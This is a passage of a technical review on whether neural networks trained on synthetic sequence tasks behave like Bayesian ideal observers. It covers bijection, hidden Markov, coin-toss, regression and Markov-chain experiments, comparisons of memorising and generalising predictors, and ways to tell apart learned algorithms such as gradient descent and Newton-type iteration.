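Suppose a network in the bijection task has seen the pairs 3→7, 12→1, 5→18 and 9→4, and must predict the output for 14. Of the 20! possible mappings, 16! are consistent with the four pairs. Each of the 16 unused outputs is paired with 14 in 15! of these, so each has a posterior predictive probability of 15!/16!, or 1/16.

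A simpler procedure gives the same answer. It keeps a list of the 20 outputs, crosses out each one that appears, and divides the probability equally among the rest. It ignores the inputs, so the list would be identical if the same four inputs and outputs had been paired in any of the 23 other possible ways. The posterior over mappings would differ, because no mapping fits two different sets of pairings. The list is enough to match the ideal observer's predictions, but it contains no hypothesis about the mapping as a whole.

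Agarwal and colleagues stress that there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, far too many to memorize. This rules out a network that stores mappings, but not one that uses the crossing-out rule, which doesn't require storing any. They explain an LSTM's success at this task in the same way, noting that it only has to track which outputs have already appeared. Their transformer was also almost perfect when an input recurred. This does require information about which input went with which output, but the network only has to look up one earlier pair.

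The paper describes its main claim as "a statement about the input-output function the transformer computes", and the bijection result supports that claim. But it also claims that the network eliminates hypotheses step by step, which requires evidence from inside the network.

### The geometric evidence

Attention compares a list of numbers at the current position, called a query, with a list at each earlier position, called a key, and takes most of its information from positions whose keys align with the query. Agarwal and colleagues found that the first-layer keys for different input symbols were closer to being at right angles to each other than random keys were, with an average absolute cosine of 0.052 compared with 0.082. They call these keys a frame of hypotheses, but each key represents a symbol rather than a mapping. Distinct keys would also help any network that has to tell 20 symbols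 apart.

In deeper layers, the queries aligned with fewer keys. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as the network focusing on the hypotheses that remain possible. A network that crosses out outputs would also have to separate used symbols from unused ones, so this pattern is not clear evidence for either account.

They also found that, late in training, attention outputs lay along a smooth curve ordered by posterior entropy. But in the bijection task with no repeated inputs, the entropy at the kth pair is log₂(21 − k) whatever the mapping. A curve ordered by entropy is therefore also ordered by the number of pairs seen, so a simple counter could produce it.

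Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one attention component in the first layer mattered far more than the others. The network's accuracy evidently depends on these parts, but a crossing-out rule spread over several layers could fail in the same way.

The hidden Markov task provides more suggestive evidence. In Mamba, the network from the first section that carries a running summary forward, the final-layer activations formed five clusters, each corresponding to a different most likely hidden state. The ideal prediction in this task depends on the belief state, which raises the separate question of what any accurate predictor must represent.

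### Sequences longer than those in training

Agarwal and colleagues trained the hidden Markov transformer on sequences with 20 predictions and tested it on longer ones. The table also includes a version trained with attention switched off in its top two layers.

| Predictions per sequence | Full transformer, entropy error (bits) | No attention in top two layers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
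| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The two versions give nearly the same answers at the training length but very different ones beyond it. An error of 1.79 bits is large, since the entropy of five outcomes is at most 2.32 bits. A tiny error at the training length therefore does not determine which function a network computes on longer sequences.

The full transformer's error grew smoothly past the twentieth prediction. Agarwal and colleagues call this strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. The smooth growth is good evidence against a calculation tied to 20 fixed positions. But the error at 50 predictions was almost 400 times the error at 20, and if the network applied the forward algorithm exactly, its error would grow only from rounding.

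A predictor that uses only the most recent symbols would also show no jump in error on sequences longer than those in training. It can be very accurate because old observations soon have little effect. If a process has two hidden states and stays in its current state 70% of the time, the effect of an old observation on the log odds of the current state shrinks by at least 60% with every step, so less than 0.1% of it remains after eight steps.

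*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes such a network, a one-layer transformer trained on a three-state process. Its learned output weights closely matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. Agarwal and colleagues used a much larger network, which may work differently. But the usual forward algorithm calculates each belief state from the previous one, and their transformer has only nine layers for 20 successive updates, so it must combine or skip some steps.

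### A task that needs the pairings

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) provides a better test of hypothesis elimination, using a task that the crossing-out rule would fail. The mappings rearrange 16 symbols. Half are arbitrary bijections, and the other half are *involutions*, which swap symbols in pairs, so if 3 goes to 9 then 9 goes to 3.

Suppose that the first pair is 3→9 and the next input is 9. An involution never sends a symbol to itself, so the first pair had a probability of 1/15 under an involution and 1/16 under an arbitrary bijection. The posterior probability of an involution is therefore 16/31. An involution would now certainly give 3, while an arbitrary bijection could give any of the 15 unused symbols. The ideal observer assigns 3 a probability of

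16/31 + (15/31) × (1/15) = 17/31, or about 55%.

The crossing-out rule would assign it only 1/15, or about 7%.

A transformer with 2.8 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.011 bits on this task. The error was 0.009 bits when the researchers randomly relabelled the symbols in every sequence. It was still small, about 0.077 bits, when the alternative to an involution was a mapping that moves symbols in cycles of three.

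These results exclude the crossing-out rule for this network, but not every shortcut. A network could look up the partner of the current input and set its confidence based on the position in the sequence and whether earlier swaps had held. The order of the inputs makes this easier, because a test of a swap regularly follows two new inputs. Dalal and colleagues leave for future work whether the network represents both kinds of mapping or only recognizes swaps.

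### Where networks fall short

Dalal and colleagues replaced the involutions with *rotations*, which add the same number to every symbol and wrap around after 15. With ordinary numbers as symbols, the small transformer's error was 0.12 bits, and a version with 152 million weights reduced it to 0.005. They then relabelled the symbols in every sequence and put a key to the new labels at the start. The ideal observer can use the key to undo the relabelling, so its predictions are as good as before. But the small transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a version with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17.

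The failing networks had learned to rule out used outputs but not to recognize rotations. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the ideal observer has about 0.06 bits of uncertainty left, while an observer that only rules out used outputs has 3.7 bits. As with the scrambled gratings in the second section, applying a reversible change that cannot affect the ideal score shows what the network failed to learn.

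Further experiments ruled out unfamiliar symbols as the cause, since the error was only 0.009 bits when the new labels stayed the same in every sequence. A network trained only to read the key was always right, but one trained to read the key and then add a number was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Networks also failed to recognize mappings that multiply by one number and add another, even when the symbols were ordinary numbers. The proof about log loss applies equally to all of these tasks, so we can't use it to predict which ones a network will learn.

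Feder and Urbanke found that transformers fell short of the ideal observer, but by less when they were larger and trained for longer. In their hardest task, each visible symbol stands for a pair of hidden symbols that follow separate random processes, and the table linking them changes with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal observer's loss was 0.038 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the exact process. For two-layer transformers, this extra loss was about 0.14 bits, slightly worse than the 0.124 of an ideal observer whose model leaves out the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040.

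The ideal observer in this task averages over about 259 million possible tables. A network with at most 26 million weights almost certainly does not score each table separately, so it must come close to the ideal some other way. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that attention collects the relevant counts and later operations turn them into a forecast.

They also predicted losses in situations outside the training data. In one test, they took a network trained on pairs with a fixed table and shuffled the table without warning. They calculated that the ideal observer would have a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol, and the network's loss after 1,024 symbols was 2.309. In another, they changed the process behind one or both members of the pair partway through a sequence. Changing both should double the added loss, from 0.173 to 0.345 bits, and the measured value was 0.350.

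These matches are more informative than a good score on familiar data, because training does not reward the right answer in either situation. They are strong evidence that the network treats the two members of a pair separately. However, Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the members separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling, and they conclude that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

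### Comparing network designs

Agarwal and colleagues also trained four designs of similar size on the same data, with the same training settings for each task. The fourth, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has no attention or memory and receives the whole sequence at once.

| Design | Bijection, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov model, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
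| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

They explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving an earlier item by its content. In their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and MLPs have none.

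All four designs have the same ideal predictor, so the differences must come from what each design can compute or what it readily learns. An LSTM with an error of 0.411 bits is not running the forward algorithm accurately. A small error is weaker evidence about which algorithm a network runs, since three very different designs come within about 0.01 bits of the ideal on bijections.

It is also risky to judge an architecture from one trained network. The transformer that Agarwal and colleagues optimized for hidden Markov models had an error of 0.000075 bits on that task. The transformer in the table is about the same size, but its error is more than 600 times larger. That difference is far greater than the gap between the transformer and Mamba in the table, and the optimized transformer would easily beat Mamba.

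The architectures rank differently in other experiments. Xie and colleagues found that LSTMs did better than transformers on prompts from hidden Markov models, although their task had five fixed concepts instead of a new process for each sequence. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites evidence that transformers learn some hidden Markov models worse than networks with a recurrent memory do. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports that MLPs can match transformers with the same amount of computation.

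Identical training settings do not give every design an equal chance, because a learning rate that works well for one may work badly for another. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their results show what each design achieved under standard training, not the limits of what it can do. They note that different starting weights can improve Mamba's ability to copy earlier items, which is close to the ability that was weakest in their comparison.

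## How do rival ideal observers show what a network has learned?

A network that closely matches one ideal observer may match another just as closely. Researchers can learn more from the comparison by building several ideal observers with different priors and measuring which one the network's predictions match best.

Suppose a machine makes coins whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a network trains on tosses of only two of them, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. The *memorising predictor* is the ideal observer whose prior covers only those two coins. The *generalising predictor* is the ideal observer whose prior covers every coin the machine could make, so it uses Laplace's rule. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the 80% coin is 16 times as probable as the other, and the memorising predictor gives the next head a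 probability of 0.76. The generalising predictor gives it 7/12, or 0.58.

The memorising predictor has the lowest possible average loss on the training coins. If a network follows the generalising predictor instead, its training loss is higher than it could be, so the argument about log loss from the previous section can't explain the match.

### A limited set of regression tasks

The best-known comparison of this kind is in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task is a list w of eight hidden numbers. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output y = w·x plus normal noise of variance σ² = 0.25, and predicts each output from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a standard normal distribution and reused them throughout training, with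 fresh inputs and noise every time.

The loss is squared error, so both ideal observers estimate w by its posterior mean and multiply the estimate by the new input. With a normal prior over all possible tasks, the posterior mean is *ridge regression*:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X has one row for each input so far, y lists the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero, the centre of the prior. With a prior that covers only the M training tasks, the posterior mean is an average of those tasks, weighted by how well each explains the examples:

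ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²].

The two predictors can give very different estimates when there is a single hidden number, w. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the only example is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates w as 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. The memorising predictor estimates it as 0.96, because the example fits w = 1 much better than w = −1 and no other value is possible.

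With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched the memorising predictor's. The network did well on the training tasks but badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and began to do much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more sequences from the same tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, this made the network more specialised, as one would expect. But with 32,768 tasks or more, the extra training brought it closer to ridge regression. They call the point where the effect reverses a task-diversity threshold. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change the threshold.

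The network above the threshold is described as "non-Bayesian" in the sense that it is not the ideal observer for its own training tasks. Its predictions are still close to those of a Bayesian observer with a different prior.

### Four candidates for Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 such chains, each with ten symbols. They compared the networks with four predictors. Each predictor either compares the sequence with the chains seen in training ("retrieval") or estimates the probabilities from the sequence alone ("inference"), and it uses the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs.

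Inference from pairs is Laplace's rule applied separately to each symbol. After symbol i, it gives symbol j the probability

(1 + number of times j has followed i) / (10 + number of times i has been followed by anything).

Suppose a sequence of 201 symbols alternates between A and B and ends in A. The probability that B comes next is 101/110, or 0.92, under inference from pairs, but 100/201, or about 0.5, under inference from single symbols.

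Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the candidates apart. In the first, they shuffled the symbols of a sequence, which preserves the single-symbol frequencies but destroys the information in pairs. If shuffling greatly changed how far the network's predictions were from the true chain, the network must have been using pairs. In the second, they gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains. If a network doesn't use its training chains, its predictions should be about equally close to both sets.

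The two tests divided the networks into four groups according to the number of training chains and the length of training. The KL divergence between the networks' predictions and each candidate's gave the same grouping. Networks trained on few chains ended up closest to retrieval, while those trained on many ended up closest to inference.

Park and colleagues also fitted each network's predictions as a weighted average of the four candidates, using only sequences from the training chains. The fit was almost perfect. The same weights also predicted how the network's performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. This was a harder test, because the weights had not been fitted to those chains.

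The results depended strongly on the network and the data. When the researchers made the network's internal representation four times as wide, inference from pairs did not appear until they used 16 times as many chains, 1,024 in all. With two symbols instead of ten, it almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

### Generalisation that fades

Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks often generalise well for a while and then lose the ability. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on 64 chains came to resemble inference from pairs after about 1,000 training steps. It then drifted towards retrieval from pairs, which has a lower loss on the training chains. Its predictions for new chains got worse while its training loss kept falling smoothly.

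Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the same pattern in regression. They trained two-layer transformers on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, or on an unlimited supply. All the task sets shared one task, so they could compare every network on the same 512 sequences. They recorded the predictions at many points in training and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those predictions varied most.

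The analysis's second direction corresponded to the difference between the memorising and generalising predictors, even though the analysis used neither. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks' paths bent towards ridge regression before turning to the memorising predictor. This is good evidence that the contrast is present in the networks' behaviour and isn't just a product of the researchers' choice of candidates. However, the first two directions together accounted for only 27.5% of the variance in the predictions, so the networks also differed in many other ways.

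Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes during training. Training first favors a simple solution with a moderate loss, which is later replaced by a more complex solution with a lower loss. They tested this explanation by estimating the networks' complexity with the *local learning coefficient*, which roughly measures how many parameters a solution effectively uses.

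### A formula for the trade-off

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into numerical predictions. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, linear regression, and classifying items as one of two types. They then modelled each network as a weighted average of the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G. The logarithm of the odds in favour of M after N training steps is

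η = γN¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − C.

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. C is the penalty for its greater complexity, ln 2 · (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ), where K_M and K_G are the compressed sizes of the two predictors' code and data. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its size grows with the number of tasks. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the network's predictions.

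For example, if α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and C is 10, then η = 0.1√N − 10. After 2,500 steps, η is −5 and the memorising predictor has a weight of less than 1%. The two predictors have equal weight at 10,000 steps, and by 14,400 steps the memorising predictor's weight is 88%. If adding tasks doubled C and halved ΔL, the predictors would not have equal weight until 160,000 steps. Most researchers would have stopped training long before then and concluded that the network had permanently learned to generalise.

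Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in 72 settings, each with 11 training runs, and fitted only three numbers per setting. In regression it explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average, and in classification it matched 92% of their predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

Some of this success came from adjustments. In three classification settings, the compressed code sizes did not favour memorising a few items as much as the networks did, so the researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five. The formula also does not predict that networks trained at a constant learning rate tended to level off before they reached the memorising predictor.

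The formula also differs from full Bayesian inference in that its weights depend on training and not on the sequence the network is processing. An ideal observer unsure which prior applied would use that sequence to update its weights too. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, it would be almost certain that the coin was neither of the two training coins. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, where this difference matters least.

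### What relative distance hides

Wurgaft and colleagues summarize a network h by its relative distance from the two predictors:

½ [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)].

This measure is 0 if the network's predictions equal those of the generalising predictor and 1 if they equal those of the memorising predictor. The distance d is a symmetrical version of the KL divergence or a Euclidean distance, depending on the task.

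They use this measure to dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their runs with many tasks, the network approached both predictors during training but approached the memorising one faster, so its relative distance kept rising.

A network can get closer to the generalising predictor even as its relative distance shifts towards the memorising predictor. Suppose that for two test inputs the generalising predictor gives 0 and 0, and the memorising predictor gives 1 and 0. The network gives 0.1 and 2 early in training, and 0.2 and 1 later. Its squared distance from the generalising predictor falls from 4.01 to 1.04, and its squared distance from the memorising predictor falls from 4.81 to 1.64. The relative distance, calculated from these squared distances, rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Both squared distances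 fall mainly because the network's output on the second input, where both predictors give 0, drops from 2 to 1.

So the rising relative distance does not contradict what Raventós and colleagues measured. It suggests that their networks might eventually have shifted towards memorising, but the evidence is indirect. The runs that Wurgaft and colleagues highlight had 256 or 512 tasks and lasted 100,000 steps, whereas even the smaller network in the earlier work had a threshold above 2,000 tasks.

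The example also shows why researchers should report absolute distances, as Wurgaft and colleagues do in their appendix. This network was far from both predictors, although its relative distance of 0.1 could be mistaken for a close match with the generalising one.

### The best of the candidates supplied

A comparison can only find the best match among the candidates that researchers include. Raventós and colleagues therefore considered a third possibility, that the network might have memorised its training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each training task in the memorising predictor's prior with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still did better than this predictor, which counts against imprecise memorisation as the explanation.

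The best-matching ideal observer can also change with the test sequence. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on two kinds of sequence: in the first, each symbol depends on the previous symbol, and in the second, on the previous three. The paper compared the transformer's predictions with a uniform guess and with three predictors based on how often each symbol had followed the last one, two or three symbols. The transformer matched the one-symbol predictor on sequences of the first kind and the three-symbol predictor on sequences of the second.

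A researcher who tested only one kind of sequence would have described the network incorrectly. Deora and colleagues explain both results with a single Bayesian observer whose prior covers both kinds. The three-symbol hypothesis can account for any one-symbol sequence, but it spreads its probability over many more possible sequences, so it gives less probability to a simple one. The observer therefore favors the simpler hypothesis when both fit.

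Different ideal observers can best match a network's predictions at different positions in the same sequence. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict several interleaved series of numbers, with a label marking the start of each segment. When an earlier series resumed, a network could identify it either from the label or from the numbers that followed. The networks used the label to predict the first value after it, then relied mainly on the numbers to predict later values. Daniels and colleagues conclude that neither hypothesis fully explains the predictions. Averaging over all positions would have favoured whichever hypothesis fit more of the positions.

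Two algorithms that compute the same function are even harder to tell apart. For example, gradient descent can reach the same regression estimates as the ridge formula, and no choice of prior will distinguish them. One study of Markov chains therefore compares the network with ideal observers and also traces the circuits inside it.

### Two priors with the same mean prediction

Raventós and colleagues, like many others who study regression, compared single-number predictions. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) points out that two quite different priors can lead to the same single-number prediction in every case.

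A simplified, noise-free version of their example has two hidden numbers, w₁ and w₂. Under the first prior, they are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Under the second, one of them, chosen with equal probability, is zero, and the other is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Both observers are given the input (1, 1) with the output 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1.

For the first observer, every pair with that sum is possible, and (0.5, 0.5) is the most probable. For the second, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, each with probability one half. The posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5) for both, so they give the same mean prediction for any new input.

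For the input (1, −1), the output is w₁ − w₂. Both observers predict 0 on average, but the first predicts a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.41, while the second allows only the values 1 and −1. Comparing only mean predictions would show no difference between the observers at this point in the sequence, however many inputs a researcher tried.

Comparing whole distributions solves the problem in this example, but not in general. Observers with different priors can agree about the next outcome but disagree about longer sequences. Suppose one observer is sure that a coin is fair, and another thinks every probability of heads is equally likely. Both give the first toss a 50% chance of heads, but the first observer gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, and the second gives it 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3.

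### Recovering the prior from long continuations

Aswadi and colleagues use this fact to estimate a network's implicit prior and posterior without a list of candidates. They demonstrate the method on a transformer trained on coins for which every probability of heads was equally likely. The prompt is 5 heads in 32 tosses, as in the first section.

1. Ask the network for the probability that the next toss is heads. Draw a toss at random with that probability and add it to the sequence.
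2. Repeat this until the network has generated 450 further tosses.
3. Calculate the share of heads in the completed sequence. This is one estimate of the coin's probability of heads.
4. Start again from the same 32 tosses, 1,000 times in all. The spread of the estimates approximates the network's posterior.
5. Run the procedure again without a prompt. The spread of those estimates approximates its prior.

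An ideal observer's estimates after this prompt would centre on 0.176, with a standard deviation of about 0.064. The transformer's estimates closely followed this distribution, and its estimates without a prompt were close to uniform. For regression, the third step uses ordinary least squares on the completed list of examples, and for Markov chains it counts how often each symbol follows each other symbol.

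The method requires the network's predictions to be *exchangeable*, meaning the probability it gives a sequence must not depend on the order of the outcomes. De Finetti's theorem states that if this holds for sequences of every length, the predictions are exactly those of a Bayesian observer with some prior over the outcome frequencies. If the network then continued a sequence forever by sampling from its own predictions, the outcome frequencies would converge to one draw from that observer's posterior. For Markov chains, the condition is different: the probability may depend only on the first symbol and the number of transitions of each kind, and every symbol must keep recurring.

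If the condition fails, the method still produces a result, but the result may be meaningless. For example, a predictor that always gives a 90% chance of repeating the last toss is not exchangeable, because it assigns head, head, tail nine times the probability of head, tail, head. About half the tosses in its long continuations are heads, so the estimates would cluster around 0.5, as they would for a predictor that assigns a high probability to the coin being fair.

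Weaker conditions also suffice, such as the predictions becoming exchangeable in the long run. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their networks, and they know of no practical test. They argue that a match between the recovered distribution and a known reference is enough by itself to validate the result.

They applied the method to regression, balls drawn from urns, and Markov chains. In networks trained on only four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched the set of training tasks. After prompts from those tasks, the recovered posteriors matched the memorising predictor's. The match was loosest for Markov chains, where each task has 90 free parameters. In all three families, the posterior moved towards the generalising predictor's as the number of training tasks grew. At intermediate numbers of tasks, it approached the generalising predictor's early in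 training and later moved away. Both earlier findings therefore held under the new method.

The advantage of using continuations over an ordinary comparison was clearest with the urns. The recovered posteriors showed the shift from memorising to generalising, but a direct comparison of predictions over the first 16 draws did not.

The result was less clear for the regression network on prompts from new tasks, where its recovered posterior matched neither reference. The network may have had some third posterior, or its predictions may not have met the conditions, and Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which. The method therefore has the least support, and its results are hardest to interpret, when researchers don't already know the answer.

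Aswadi and colleagues also take the agreement of both prior and posterior as a sign that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. This goes beyond the evidence, because the counter from the first section, which only keeps two tallies, would generate continuations with exactly the same spread.

### Choosing inputs that divide the candidates

Researchers can also sharpen a comparison by testing the network on inputs where the candidates' predictions differ most. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte introduced this approach in *Controversial stimuli* (2020), which compared image-recognition networks as models of human vision. Most such networks recognize ordinary pictures correctly, so those pictures hardly distinguish them. The researchers instead generated images that different networks classified differently, and asked people what they saw. The best predictors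 of people's answers were networks that model how images are distributed, rather than only how to label them, but none predicted the answers fully. In 2023 Golan and other colleagues did the same for language models, using pairs of sentences that two models ranked differently by probability.

The method also applies to trained networks if ideal observers are the candidates and the network replaces the human participants. For the earlier example of the network trained on the 80% and 20% coins, the table shows the probability each of the two predictors gives that the next toss is heads, after ten tosses.

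| Heads in 10 tosses | Memorising | Generalising | KL divergence (bits) | Share of training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.105 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.010 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.095 | 5.4% |

Eight heads is one of the two most common results in training, but it is a poor test because a network that gives 0.78 could be a slightly inaccurate version of either predictor. After six heads, an error of that size would not hide which predictor the network matches. Five heads cannot distinguish the predictors at all.

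In regression, the two predictors usually differ most when the network has seen few examples, particularly fewer than there are hidden numbers. Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising predictor does badly. A network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as that predictor. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the memorising predictor but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

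The inputs on which the candidates' predictions differ most are often unlike anything in the training data. Training barely constrains a network's predictions on such inputs, so the network may match none of the candidates, or match one that it doesn't match on familiar inputs. In the coin example, a researcher can avoid this problem by using sequences with six heads, for which the candidates' predictions differ clearly and which still make up almost 5% of the training sequences of that length.

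## Can behaviour separate algorithms that reach the same answer?

Comparing rival priors cannot distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function, but the algorithms may leave different errors if they stop early. The most closely studied case is in-context linear regression, where a direct solution, gradient descent, and a faster method related to Newton's all lead to the same optimal answer. That answer is ridge regression when the outputs are noisy and least squares when they are not.

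### Three routes to least squares

In noise-free linear regression, each of n examples has a list of inputs xⱼ and an output yⱼ = w·xⱼ. The inputs form the rows of a matrix X and the outputs form a list y, with S = XᵀX/n and b = Xᵀy/n. With enough examples, the correct weights are the only solution of Sw = b. The *curvature* of the loss in each direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it. In directions of low curvature, the loss is nearly flat, and changing the weights hardly affects the predictions.

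Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

w ← w + η(b − Sw).

Here η is the step size. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ.

The Newton-type method builds up an estimate M of the inverse of S and uses the weights w = Mb:

M ← 2M − MSM.

Each iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains, so the error shrinks faster with each step. Such methods are second-order because they correct for curvature, whereas gradient descent is first-order.

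A direct solution calculates the inverse exactly. One way to do this is the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse as each example arrives and needs no further refinement after the last one. The formula requires division, whereas the other two methods only multiply, add and subtract.

Suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, and the step size is 1. Gradient descent removes all the error in the steep direction in one step, but only 1% of the remaining error per step in the flat direction. The table shows how much error is left in the flat direction if the Newton-type method starts from M = I.

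| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton-type iteration | Direct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 72% | 0 |
| 7 | 93% | 28% | 0 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.003% | 0 |

If both curvatures were 1, all three methods would be exact after a single step, and no test of their answers could separate them. The ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest is the *condition number*, here 100. The algorithms are easier to tell apart on badly conditioned inputs, where this ratio is high.

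An average score can still hide the difference between algorithms. Suppose both true weights are 1 and the test inputs vary in the same way as the examples. After ten steps, gradient descent has an average squared error of 0.01 × 0.904², or about 0.008, compared with 1.01 for always predicting zero. The error is small because few test inputs extend far in the flat direction, but for an input that lies entirely in that direction, gradient descent predicts only about 10% of the correct output.

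### Building each algorithm into a transformer

Proofs that suitable weights exist supported the idea that transformers might run such algorithms. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how one attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. The layer uses *linear attention*, which omits the softmax, the operation that normally turns attention scores into positive shares that sum to one.

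Let eⱼ be the current error on example j, whose input is xⱼ. The layer multiplies each error by the dot product of xⱼ and the new input x, which measures how well they match, and sums the results to get Σ eⱼ(xⱼ·x). A gradient step changes the prediction for x by η/n times this sum. The layer can make the same correction at every example's position, so the next layer receives updated errors. The network therefore never needs to store the weights w.

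*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer that implements the Newton-type method. Each position stores Mx beside x. Attention compares x with every Mxⱼ and sums the Mxⱼ, weighted by these comparisons, to get MSMx. The rest of the layer computes 2Mx − MSMx. Each iteration takes one layer, and k iterations take k + 8 layers including setup and readout.

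*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives constructions for both a gradient step and a Sherman–Morrison update. The Sherman–Morrison update requires a division, which the construction performs using layer normalization, an operation that rescales the numbers at each position to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For d unknown weights, the Sherman–Morrison construction needs space for about d² numbers at a position, while gradient descent needs about d.

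A construction proves that a network could run an algorithm, but it doesn't prove that training produces such a network. All three rival algorithms have constructions, so having one is no reason to prefer an algorithm over the others. The constructions are still useful because they show how many layers and how much space each algorithm needs, at least when built that way.

Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues (2023) gave a stronger kind of proof. They showed that, for a single layer of linear attention, the weights with the lowest training loss carry out one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which rescales each direction of the gradient by a fixed amount. But that network is too shallow to run the longer calculations in dispute.

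### Matching the final answers

Akyürek and colleagues also trained transformers, mostly on problems with eight unknown weights and 40 examples. On noise-free data, the predictions of a 16-layer network closely matched those of least squares, with a squared difference, scaled for the size of the problem, below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One step of gradient descent, one pass of gradient descent using a single example at a time, and nearest-neighbour prediction all matched the network less well. On noisy data, the best match was ridge regression with the penalty that Bayes' rule requires.

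These results identify the function the network computes. They rule out one step of gradient descent, because it gives different answers, but they don't rule out a thousand steps. Akyürek and colleagues assign this evidence to Marr's computational level and treat how the network computes the function as a separate question.

The best-matching algorithm varied more when the researchers changed the number of layers. One-layer networks best matched a single step of gradient descent, though not closely. Networks with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The researchers describe these changes as transitions between algorithms.

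The change from ridge regression to least squares could also come from one iterative algorithm that gets further in deeper networks. In the worked example, ten steps of gradient descent recover 100% of the steep weight and 10% of the flat one. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 on the same scale recovers 91% and 9%. Both shrink the weights that the data determine least well, so an iterative least-squares calculation that stops early can look like a completed calculation with a different prior.

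The amount of space a network needs also helps identify its algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues found that 16 numbers per position were enough to come close to ridge-like solutions for problems with eight unknown weights. A full 8-by-8 inverse contains 64 numbers, so these networks probably don't store one at a single position, as the Sherman–Morrison construction does, though they could spread it over many.

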